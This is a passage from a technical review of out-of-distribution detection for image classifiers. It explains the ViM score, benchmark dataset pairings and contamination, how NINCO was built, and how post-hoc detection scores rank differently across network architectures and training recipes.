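If the training features in the example extend mainly along the first two coordinates and $D = 2$, the residual of (4, 0, 2) is (0, 0, 2), which has length 2. The third coordinate still adds 2 to each logit, so the residual is not in the null space. *NECO* (2023), which introduces a related score, also distinguishes NuSA, whose directions come from the weights, from ViM, whose directions come from an analysis of the training features.

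Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the residual ignores all deviations within the principal space and gives every direction outside it the same weight. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary less. The residual also needs no class labels.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), OOD images still tended to have longer residuals after all features were scaled to unit length, on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This is evidence against the explanation that OOD features have longer residuals simply because they are longer overall.

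### From the residual to an extra logit

Softmax is sensitive to scale, so a residual of 3 would have almost no effect next to a logit of 12. ViM therefore multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$, which it computes once from $K$ training images:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} r(x_i)}.$$

This makes the average virtual logit equal to the average largest logit. If the largest logit averages 12 and the residual averages 3, $\alpha$ is 4.

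The virtual logit $\alpha\, r(x)$ then joins the $C$ original logits in the softmax, and the virtual class receives the probability

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}}.$$

A high $p_0$ means that the image looks unfamiliar. We can find a simpler score with the same ranking by dividing $p_0$ by $1 - p_0$, which cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm:

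$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \alpha\, r(x) - \log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}.$$

The left side is a strictly increasing function of $p_0$, so the ranking stays the same. The last term is the energy score. Reversing the sign so that a higher score means more ID gives

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\, r(x).$$

The table applies these formulas to three images, with three classes and $\alpha = 4$.

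| Image | Logits | Residual | Energy | $p_0$ | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 1 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| B | 9, 3, 1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 0.99 | −5.0 |
| C | 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.97 | −3.7 |

Energy does not separate A from B, and the residual does not separate A from C. ViM ranks A as the most familiar of the three, and a threshold of 0 would accept only A.

$p_0$ is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an image is OOD. For example, an ID image whose largest logit (12) and residual (3) are both average also has a virtual logit of 12, so its $p_0$ is about 0.5 if its other logits are much lower. The threshold therefore still has to come from ID scores.

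ViM adds little computation. With 2,048 feature values and $D = 1{,}000$, finding the residual takes about 2.1 million multiplications, roughly as many as the classifier's final layer. Wang and colleagues scored 17,632 images in 1.5 seconds with ViM and 2,135 seconds with Mahalanobis distance, excluding the time to run the network. As with the timings in the previous section, most of this gap probably comes from the implementation.

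### Choosing α and the number of directions

Wang and colleagues define $\alpha$ this way to give features and logits equal importance. However, matching the averages does not ensure this, because only differences between images affect the ranking. If the residual varies only between 2.9 and 3.1, the virtual logit varies by just 0.8. The largest logit may vary by several units, so energy would largely determine the ranking.

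Changing $\alpha$ can change the ranking, and therefore the achievable TPR. Wang and colleagues multiplied it by various factors on BiT and ViT-B/16, and the original value worked best overall. They could easily tune it for some kinds of OOD image, but struggled to improve detection on all datasets at once. An operator who doesn't know which OOD images to expect therefore has little basis for choosing another value.

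The number of directions in the principal space, $D$, also has to be chosen in advance. With $D = N$, no direction is left over, so every residual is zero and $\alpha$ is undefined. With $D = 0$, the residual is the length of the whole shifted feature. Wang and colleagues suggest setting $D$ to the number of classes, reasoning that each class occupies roughly one direction. If there are fewer feature values than classes, they suggest setting $D$ between $N/3$ and $2N/3$.

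Their experiments set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 feature values and to 512 for the others. Performance changed little over a wide range of $D$ on BiT and ViT-B/16. All of these networks classified ImageNet, so the result may not carry over to small networks with few classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues later kept the values of 1,000 and 512 for larger networks, but set $D$ to half the number of feature values for networks with fewer than 768 feature values. That rule gives 256 directions for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which has 512 feature values, while setting $D$ to the number of classes gives 10.

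### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues compared ViM with eight other post-hoc scores on ImageNet networks, using 200,000 training images to estimate the principal space. The four OOD datasets were textures, iNaturalist plants, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs that they had people check one by one. On BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91%, compared with 86.62% for Mahalanobis distance, the best of the other scores. The table gives the AUROC on each dataset and the average FPR95.

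| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 79.7% |
| KL matching | 89.0% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| Residual | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 41.5% |

ViM did better than both energy and the residual on all four datasets, so the two terms contain complementary information on this network. The ImageNet-O figures need some caution because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues explain, its images were selected for receiving confident predictions from a ResNet-50, which puts output-based scores at a disadvantage. Without this dataset, ViM's average AUROC is about 3 points higher than that of ReAct, the next best score.

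The FPR95 on textures was 4.7%, so ViM could accept at least 95% of ID images under a 5% limit on the FPR. On the other three datasets, FPR95 was between 44% and 62%, so the achievable TPR under the same limit was below 95%. The published figures do not show by how much.

On ViT-B/16, ViM barely led, with an average AUROC of 96.2% against 96.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 94.9% for energy. This network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the ImageNet-O images come from, so it may already have learned to recognise some of the objects meant to be unfamiliar.

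Wang and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks, RepVGG and ResNet-50d, and two transformers, Swin and DeiT. The table lists average AUROC, then average FPR95.

| Network | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG | 76.4% / 79.0% | 84.2% / 59.0% | 86.1% / 59.4% | 87.8% / 50.5% |
| ResNet-50d | 71.1% / 78.4% | 87.0% / 58.6% | 88.3% / 55.7% | 89.2% / 52.6% |
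| Swin | 87.8% / 35.1% | 92.9% / 37.4% | 92.2% / 40.4% | 94.1% / 31.0% |
| DeiT | 72.8% / 70.1% | 84.2% / 74.1% | 85.0% / 73.2% | 85.3% / 70.0% |

ViM had the highest average AUROC of all nine scores on each of these networks. But on DeiT, five other scores had a lower average FPR95, including the maximum softmax probability at 66.4% and ODIN at 63.9%. An operator who must accept 95% of ID images would have accepted fewer OOD images, on average, with either of these two scores than with ViM.

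### Where the method loses

ViM helps less when unfamiliar images have short residuals. On BiT, the average residual length was 8.16 for textures but only 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest of the four datasets. ViM ranked third on iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 56%, compared with 33% for KL matching. Wang and colleagues suggest that detecting the plants in iNaturalist requires distinguishing similar classes, and the residual contains no information about individual classes.

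If an unfamiliar image has high logits and a short residual, neither term separates it from familiar images. With $\alpha = 4$, an unfamiliar image with logits (12, 3, 1) and a residual of 2.5 has a ViM score of 2.0. This is higher than A's score of 1.0, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts this image.

On some networks, ViM does well on textures but poorly on other datasets. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ViM, on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, had an FPR95 of 15% on textures, but 72% on iNaturalist and more than 80% on each of two scene datasets. ViM's average AUROC was the same as ODIN's, at 85.9%, but its average FPR95 was worse (63% vs. 56%).

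Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ViM on 26 ImageNet networks, using 64 classes of OOD images that they had checked by hand. ViM's mean FPR95 was lower than that of the maximum softmax probability on 17 networks and higher on nine. On a BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, using ViM instead of the maximum softmax probability reduced mean FPR95 from 67.8% to 40.7%, the lowest of any score on that network. On an EfficientNet trained with a different kind of pretraining, the same change increased mean FPR95 from 63.2% to 89.2%. Wang and colleagues had acknowledged that ViM depends on the quality of the original network's features because it does not retrain the network.

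ViM can also fail on images that seem trivial to detect. In the same study, it had an FPR95 of 100% on plain black, white and grey images for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, whereas the maximum softmax probability had 0%. On at least 21 of the 26 networks, ViM had an FPR95 above 10% on more than one of 17 such synthetic tests.

The definition of $\alpha$ may explain these failures. It makes the largest logit and the virtual logit equal on average over the training images, so the average ViM score of these images lies between 0 and $\log C$, and is close to 0 if the network is usually confident. A feature exactly at the shifted origin has a residual of zero and, if the offsets cancel exactly, logits of zero. Its ViM score is then $\log C$ (about 6.9 for 1,000 classes), at least as high as the training average. Single-colour images often produce short features, which may lie near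 this origin.

ViM also uses only the residual's length and ignores its direction. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, argue that this discards useful information, because the residuals of familiar images tend to point in a direction typical of their class. *CORE* defines the residual as the part of the feature perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector, and measures how closely its direction matches the class average. It standardises this measure and the energy score by their means and standard deviations on the training images, then adds them. This gives the two terms equal spread on those images, which matching only their averages would not ensure.

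It is also unclear whether the leftover directions are the right ones to measure. Directions in which the training features vary little mostly added noise on Ren and colleagues' network but were useful on Sehwag and colleagues'. On a network like Ren and colleagues', the residual may leave out the most useful part of the feature.

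## Which pairs of datasets are scores tested on, and are they clean?

Every published AUROC or FPR95 is measured on a particular pair of datasets, one of ID images and one of OOD images. Many comparisons take their pairs from the OpenOOD benchmark. Some of its OOD sets contain many images of ID objects, which limits how well even a perfect scoring function can do.

### The OpenOOD pairings

Zhang and colleagues pair each of four ID datasets with a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. The last column lists the OOD images that developers may use to tune a method's settings.

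| ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

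ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of those classes to reduce computation. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other categories of ImageNet-21K. NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 images. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 images of 110 plant species, and Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as "striped".

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) list the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Both also use the benchmark's standard networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three datasets.

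Older pairings are still used alongside these. Mondal and colleagues also tested their method on an earlier collection of eight OOD sets for ImageNet, including Places, SUN and Species, which are absent from OpenOOD's ImageNet pairings. Two papers that each report an average FPR95 for ImageNet may therefore have tested on quite different images. For CIFAR, Mondal and colleagues' earlier collection includes resized scenes from the LSUN dataset. Zhang and colleagues exclude these images because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

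### What makes a pair near or far?

For CIFAR, the grouping depends on what the images show. The near-OOD sets show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 does. The far-OOD sets show digits, textures or scenes, and their images also differ from CIFAR images in simple visual statistics.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other classes are close to them in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted ImageNet's OOD sets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them. A lower AUROC on the near-OOD sets follows from this sorting, so it isn't independent evidence that similar classes are harder to detect.

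Near-OOD sets are harder to detect than far-OOD sets for some ID sets but not others. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC is lower on near-OOD than on far-OOD when the ID set is CIFAR-10 (88.0% vs. 90.7%) or ImageNet-1K (76.0% vs. 85.2%), but higher when it is CIFAR-100 (80.3% vs. 77.8%).

The two groups also test different abilities. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their photographs have much the same style and quality, and a score can separate them only by responding to the objects. Simple differences in colour or texture can help a score separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

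An experiment by Yahiaoui and colleagues supports this distinction. Their method records the range of each activation in groups of training images, then counts how many of a new image's activations fall outside these ranges. Earlier layers respond more to simple patterns. Adding their activations raised the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 83.5% to 89.9% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the far-OOD AUROC by about three points and the near-OOD AUROC by less than one.

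If a system always uses the same camera in the same place, its unfamiliar images will probably differ from the familiar ones in content but not in style, which makes the near-OOD results more relevant. However, the benchmark's group averages give each dataset equal weight, so they don't describe any particular stream of images. For example, NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is more than eight times as large.

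### Which images may developers tune on?

Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as in-distribution images for tuning. They use the remaining 9,000 CIFAR images and 45,000 ImageNet images as in-distribution test images. For ImageNet-200, *COOkeD* reports 1,000 images for tuning and 9,000 for testing.

The 1,000 OOD images for tuning on CIFAR come from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories that do not appear in the test data. The benchmark tries each setting of a method on the tuning images and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. Tuning on separate categories is stricter than ODIN's original procedure, which tuned on images from every OOD test set.

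The procedure still helps methods with adjustable settings more than a real deployment might. The tuning images come from the same collection as one of the OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, and an operator may not have OOD images so similar to those the detector will later encounter. The setting with the highest AUROC also may not have the highest TPR at an FPR of 5%. Neither problem affects scores without settings, such as the maximum softmax probability.

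### ID objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD for ImageNet only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. Many images in the usual OOD sets do show such objects, a problem called contamination.

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, the Places category "hayfield" coincides with the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases, only some images in a category show an object from an ImageNet class. A picture of the sky may include an airplane, a table knife may be next to a plate, and the stripes in a "striped" texture may belong to a zebra.

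Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets to measure how many contained ID objects. They ignored unclear images, which were at most 6.7% of a sample. The share with ID objects ranged from 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants to 59.5% in Places. It was 41.6% in SSB-hard, with a margin of error of about five percentage points for a sample of this size.

SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, whose labels don't reliably show whether a category overlaps with the ID classes. For example, the dictionary that organises ImageNet doesn't list "police dog" as a kind of German shepherd, but most of the "police dog" images show one. In each of the five inspected datasets drawn from ImageNet-21K, at least 20% of the images contained ID objects.

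### What would a perfect score get on a contaminated set?

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images in an OOD set show ID objects. A perfect scoring function ranks every ID image above every genuine OOD image, and scores the 100 misplaced images like other ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then accepts about 95 of the misplaced ones. The measured FPR95 is about 95/1,000, or 9.5%, even though the threshold rejects all 900 genuine OOD images.

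More generally, if a share $c$ of the OOD set is really ID, the measured FPR at any threshold is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{true}} + c\,\text{TPR}.$$

For a perfect score at a TPR of 95%, the first term is zero and the measured FPR95 is $0.95c$. The measured AUROC is $1 - c/2$, because a misplaced ID image scores below a random ID test image half the time.

Contamination distorts the achievable TPR even more. With an FPR limit of 5%, only 50 of the 1,000 images may pass, so the threshold has to reject half of the 100 misplaced images. It then also rejects half of the other ID images, so the measured achievable TPR is 50% instead of the true 100%. For an FPR limit of $a$, the measured value is $a/c$, or 100% if $c \le a$.

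The table applies these formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect score | TPR of a perfect score at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 8% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 9% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% | 9% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 12% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36% | 13% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% | 16% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 26% | 19% |
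| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 20% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 25% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 100% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 100% |

An operator who sets the threshold on a sample like SSB-hard would therefore reject most familiar images to meet a 5% limit, even with a perfect scoring function. That function would get an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, so its near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K would be only about 90%.

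Some later papers take these figures into account. *COSTARR* (2025) warns against reading too much into results on contaminated sets, but it lists OpenImage-O as 20% contaminated, which matches the figure for ImageNet-O, a different dataset with a similar name.

### Can a score beat these limits?

The limits apply to a score that treats an ID object the same way in any picture. A score can get a lower FPR95 by rejecting ID objects in unusual pictures.

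ViM seems to have rejected many images in Textures that show ID objects. Wang and colleagues removed four patterns that overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "bubbly" and "honeycombed", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in about 20% of the remaining images. A perfect scoring function would therefore have an FPR95 of about 19% on this set, but ViM had 4.7% on the BiT network. Even if every image it accepted showed an ID object, it must have rejected about three quarters of the images that did.

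Texture photographs often show a surface without the whole object. ViM's low FPR95 may therefore come partly from separating this kind of picture from others, so it is weaker evidence that ViM detects whether a known object is present.

Whether rejecting such images is a mistake depends on the application. One of the contaminated photographs shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer gave "orange" a high probability, which the benchmark counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this scoring penalizes the better network. But an operator who needs to know about the bat may prefer that the image be rejected.

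Removing the images with ID objects can also change the gap in FPR95 between two scores. On a vision transformer, it lowered the FPR95 on Species by 26 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33 points for Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual inspection could produce a dataset both difficult and clean, because a program that could do the filtering would already have to solve the detection problem. They built NINCO in three steps.

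1. They chose 64 classes, mostly animals and plants from Species, along with foods, scenes and household objects from other sources. They used dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to check that no class matched any name of an ImageNet class. Sumatran orangutans failed this check, because "orangutan" is an ImageNet class, even though the Latin name attached to it refers only to the Bornean species.
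2. They looked at every image themselves and removed it if an ID object was even partly visible. A vision transformer's five most likely classes appeared next to each image as a reminder of what to look for.
3. They also removed ambiguous images and those in which the OOD object itself was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks.

Some of the resulting classes are very hard to detect. With Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, the best combination tested, the FPR95 was 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, which the network often labelled "sea lion", and 84% for donuts, which it confused with bagels. The photographs contain enough information to distinguish the seals, since a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes fur seals as a class, labelled 92% of the images correctly.

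Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes for variety and difficulty, so the classes are not a random sample of what a deployed system might see. The average FPR95 across them is therefore useful for comparing scores but can't predict the FPR in a particular application. The researchers recommend publishing the result for each class so that readers can look up the kinds of image that matter to them.

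### Why Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O

The ViM paper introduced OpenImage-O partly because many earlier test sets relied on tags, counting every image in a category as OOD if the category's name did not match an ImageNet class. Wang and colleagues found that this made the labels noisy, for example for the "bubbly" textures and the many scenes in Places that look just like ID images.

Wang and colleagues instead started from 125,436 Flickr photographs, which the underlying collection had gathered without a fixed list of categories. A classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes for each photograph, and at least two people independently judged whether the image belonged to any of them. The dataset keeps the 17,632 images that these people agreed were OOD. Some of these images could still contain an ID object outside the ten proposed classes, which may explain some of the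 4.9% contamination found later.

The second weakness was that a narrow test set can favour a particular score. Wang and colleagues called this "hackability" and measured it by comparing the best AUROC with the average AUROC of nine scores on the BiT network.

| OOD set | Best AUROC minus average |
|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.6 points |
| iNaturalist | 6.1 points |
| Textures | 10.5 points |
| ImageNet-O | 14.4 points |

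There is limited evidence for their interpretation of a large gap as a sign that a dataset is easy to improve on. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, but its gap is almost as small as that of the much more varied OpenImage-O. ImageNet-O has the largest gap, but the way its images were selected puts output-based scores at a disadvantage, which lowers the average.

### Errors in the ID test set

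*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that the ImageNet validation set, which supplies the ID test images, also contains images of objects outside the 1,000 classes. It collects these images into a new OOD set. Because they come from the same source as the ID images, a detector can't use differences in origin to tell them apart, as it might with NINCO's photographs, which come from elsewhere.

Even a few such images can greatly affect FPR95. Suppose 6% of the ID test images are really OOD. A perfect score ranks the other 94% highest, so accepting 95% of the ID test set means accepting one sixth of the mislabelled images. If these have the same range of scores as the OOD test images, the threshold also accepts one sixth of those, and FPR95 is about 17%. With 5% or fewer mislabelled images, FPR95 would be zero. The TPR at an FPR of 5% is much less sensitive, falling only from 100% to about 94%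 in this example.

### When the network has already seen the OOD class

A more serious error is to label a class OOD when the network was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in a benchmark of scanned documents. Memos were supposed to be OOD, but they were among the training documents, including those used to define what the detector treats as familiar. The table shows the AUROC before and after deleting the memos and retraining the network.

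| Score | Memos in training | Memos deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts of the network | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.634 | 0.924 |

If a supposed OOD class is really ID, the AUROC mostly reflects how typical that class is compared with the other training classes. For a very typical class, it can fall well below 0.5. When Balachandran deliberately created the same error on CIFAR-10 with the class "cat", the better of the two distances had an AUROC of about 0.77, because cats were less typical than the other classes.

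Balachandran also proposes a test for this error that needs no retraining. It raises an alarm if a linear classifier trained with labels separates the OOD class from the ID classes with an AUROC of at least 0.95 and neither distance reaches an AUROC of 0.65. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

It then raised a single alarm on 24 standard image pairs, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD. Balachandran considers this pair clean but difficult, because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 resemble the narrower ones of CIFAR-100. Pairing whole datasets therefore seems to avoid the error. But the check covered only networks trained on CIFAR, and it does not detect contamination. It cleared STL-10 as OOD for CIFAR-10, although STL-10 shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

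*ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pretraining on images like those in the OOD sets may also inflate detection results. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K contains than with the rest. They found no substantial difference.

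## Which score separates best, and why does the ranking change?

No score separates best on every network. ASH, for example, accepts fewer OOD images than the maximum softmax probability does on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but far more on an ImageNet transformer. The ranking depends on the network's architecture and training, and on the OOD images in the test.

### Eight scores in five settings

Pasarkar and Dieng compared twelve post-hoc scores on the OpenOOD pairings. The table shows eight of them, with the average FPR95 first and the average AUROC second, both in percent. The averages cover six OOD sets for each CIFAR dataset and five for ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR figures are also averages over three networks.

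| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0 / 89.8 | 57.4 / 78.6 | 57.2 / 81.6 | 63.8 / 81.0 | 57.9 / 82.5 |
| GEN | 41.1 / 90.3 | 56.0 / 80.2 | 47.5 / 84.6 | 47.7 / 85.3 | 45.0 / 86.2 |
| ASH | 81.6 / 77.4 | 61.4 / 79.8 | 37.0 / 88.7 | 95.8 / 52.2 | 94.8 / 45.4 |
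| SCALE | 71.8 / 85.1 | 54.6 / 81.3 | 33.8 / 90.5 | 89.6 / 68.6 | 85.4 / 71.1 |
| AdaSCALE | 66.1 / 86.6 | 54.1 / 81.6 | 28.5 / 92.1 | 56.6 / 82.5 | 54.8 / 82.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 28.5 / 91.4 | 53.8 / 81.6 | 50.4 / 85.3 | 41.4 / 88.1 | 43.5 / 87.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5 / 92.2 | 56.2 / 81.7 | 54.2 / 78.9 | unclear | 51.6 / 79.6 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 26.9 / 93.1 | 52.6 / 82.3 | 36.5 / 89.3 | 41.3 / 87.5 | 39.2 / 88.8 |

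The last score is Pasarkar and Dieng's own. It measures how much more diverse the features of a class would become if the new image joined them. For each class $c$, let $u_c$ be the direction along which the unit-length training features extend most, and $\lambda_c$ their average squared extent along it. For a new image with unit-length feature $z$, the score is approximately

$$s_{\text{VNS}}(x) \approx -\sum_{c} p_c^{\gamma}\cdot 2\left(1-\frac{(u_c^\top z)^2}{\lambda_c}\right),$$

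where the sum covers only the most probable classes. An image that follows the main direction of its class as closely as the training images do adds about zero to the sum. If $\lambda_c$ is 0.8 and the image's squared extent is only 0.4, the term in brackets is 0.5 and the score falls. On some networks, the method also subtracts a similar quantity for the whole training set, as the relative Mahalanobis score does.

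Among these eight scores, the Vendi Novelty Score has the lowest average FPR95 in every setting except the ImageNet ResNet-50, where AdaSCALE and SCALE both do better. On ViT-B/16, the Vendi Novelty Score beats the relative Mahalanobis score by less than 0.1 points of FPR95 and has a lower AUROC.

The choice of score matters far more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The average FPR95 ranges from 27% to 82% across scores on CIFAR-10, but only from 53% to 61% on CIFAR-100. Even the best score on CIFAR-100 accepts, on average, more than half of the OOD images at a TPR of 95%.

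The ranking also changes between OOD sets, which the averages do not show. For the CIFAR-100 networks, GEN did better than the nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 images, with an FPR95 of 59% against 73%, but worse on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 54% against 49%. An operator who expects unfamiliar objects photographed in the same style as the training images would therefore choose a different score from one who expects another type of image.

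One entry in the table is missing because the published nearest-neighbour results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are identical on all five OOD sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Both are listed with an FPR95 of 21% on textures and 46% on plants. These figures more likely belong to the ResNet-50, because Sun and colleagues also found textures much easier than plants for a ResNet-50, but found the opposite for a vision transformer.

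### Energy and virtual-logit matching

Pasarkar and Dieng did not test energy or virtual-logit matching (ViM) separately. ASH and SCALE use the energy score, but only after editing the feature, so their failures on transformers are weak evidence of how energy performs on unedited features.

The table omits the ViM results described earlier because they come from other combinations of OOD sets. ViM's place in the ranking also changes with the network. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it beat the maximum softmax probability on only 17 of 26 ImageNet networks.

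### Why does editing the feature fail on transformers?

On the Swin-T transformer, ASH has an average AUROC of 45.4%, so it ranks a random OOD image above a random ID image more often than the reverse. SCALE's FPR95 on iNaturalist plants rises from 10% with the ResNet-50 to 75% with Swin-T and 87% with ViT-B/16.

SCALE's developers argued that scaling works because ID images have higher average activations than OOD images, but Pasarkar and Dieng point out that this need not be true for transformers. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of these methods, because transformer features can contain negative values, which can make the ratio that determines the scaling factor erratic. However, they did not test the explanation by changing the activations and measuring the effect.

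Negative activations cannot be the whole explanation either. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has none in its features, yet ASH has an FPR95 of 82% on it, more than twice that of the maximum softmax probability. The settings may have contributed, because Pasarkar and Dieng tuned the methods on random noise instead of photographs.

The first two columns of the table show the average AUROC of GEN with and without ReAct, which clips large activations. The other two show the effect of weighting the relative Mahalanobis score's class distances by the classifier's probabilities.

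| Network | GEN | GEN with ReAct | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.3% | 88.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.6% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 85.3% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 86.2% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 88.5% |

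ReAct's clipping gives a clear improvement only on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where ASH and SCALE also do well. This suggests that the network's large activations have some unusual property that all three methods benefit from, although ReAct shrinks these activations and ASH enlarges them.

Adding the classifier's probabilities to a distance also helps most on the ResNet-50. When Pasarkar and Dieng removed the probability weighting from the Vendi Novelty Score, the average AUROC fell by 4.3 points on the ResNet-50, 1.5 on Swin-T and 0.2 on ViT-B/16. Similarly, ViM, which also combines features with outputs, had a clear lead on the BiT ResNet in its original experiments and almost none on ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, the distance may already contain most of what the outputs could add.

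### Is a flexible distance better than a compact one?

Yahiaoui and colleagues describe a trade-off between Mahalanobis distance, which is more compact, and nearest-neighbour distance, which is more flexible. Operators who use nearest-neighbour distance also have to update a searchable index whenever the training set changes.

In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, the normalised relative Mahalanobis score has a lower average FPR95 than nearest-neighbour distance by two points on CIFAR-100, four on the ResNet-50 and eight on Swin-T, while nearest-neighbour distance is one point lower on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that features are normally distributed, so it should be clearly ahead if that assumption were the main weakness of Mahalanobis distance. The results agree with Müller and Hein's finding that normalising the features removes most of the weakness of Mahalanobis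 distance.

Textures are an exception. On the ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour distance has an FPR95 of 21% on textures, compared with 48% for the relative Mahalanobis score. On Swin-T, its advantage is only one percentage point, so even a score's strength on one kind of image may not carry over to another network.

### The same architecture with different training

Comparisons between a ResNet and a transformer mix the effects of architecture and training, because developers usually train the two differently. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the architecture and training images fixed. They tested 21 post-hoc methods, including energy and ViM, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Their eight OOD sets fall into four groups: near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" images such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images.

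The training recipes included the original 2015 recipe, altering or mixing the training images, contrastive and self-supervised training, longer schedules with stronger regularisation, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. None was designed to improve OOD detection. The table shows FPR95 for a selection of recipes, averaged over all 21 detection methods and eight OOD sets.

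| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 42% |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 40% |
| AugMix (altered images) | 77.6% | 41% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 63% |
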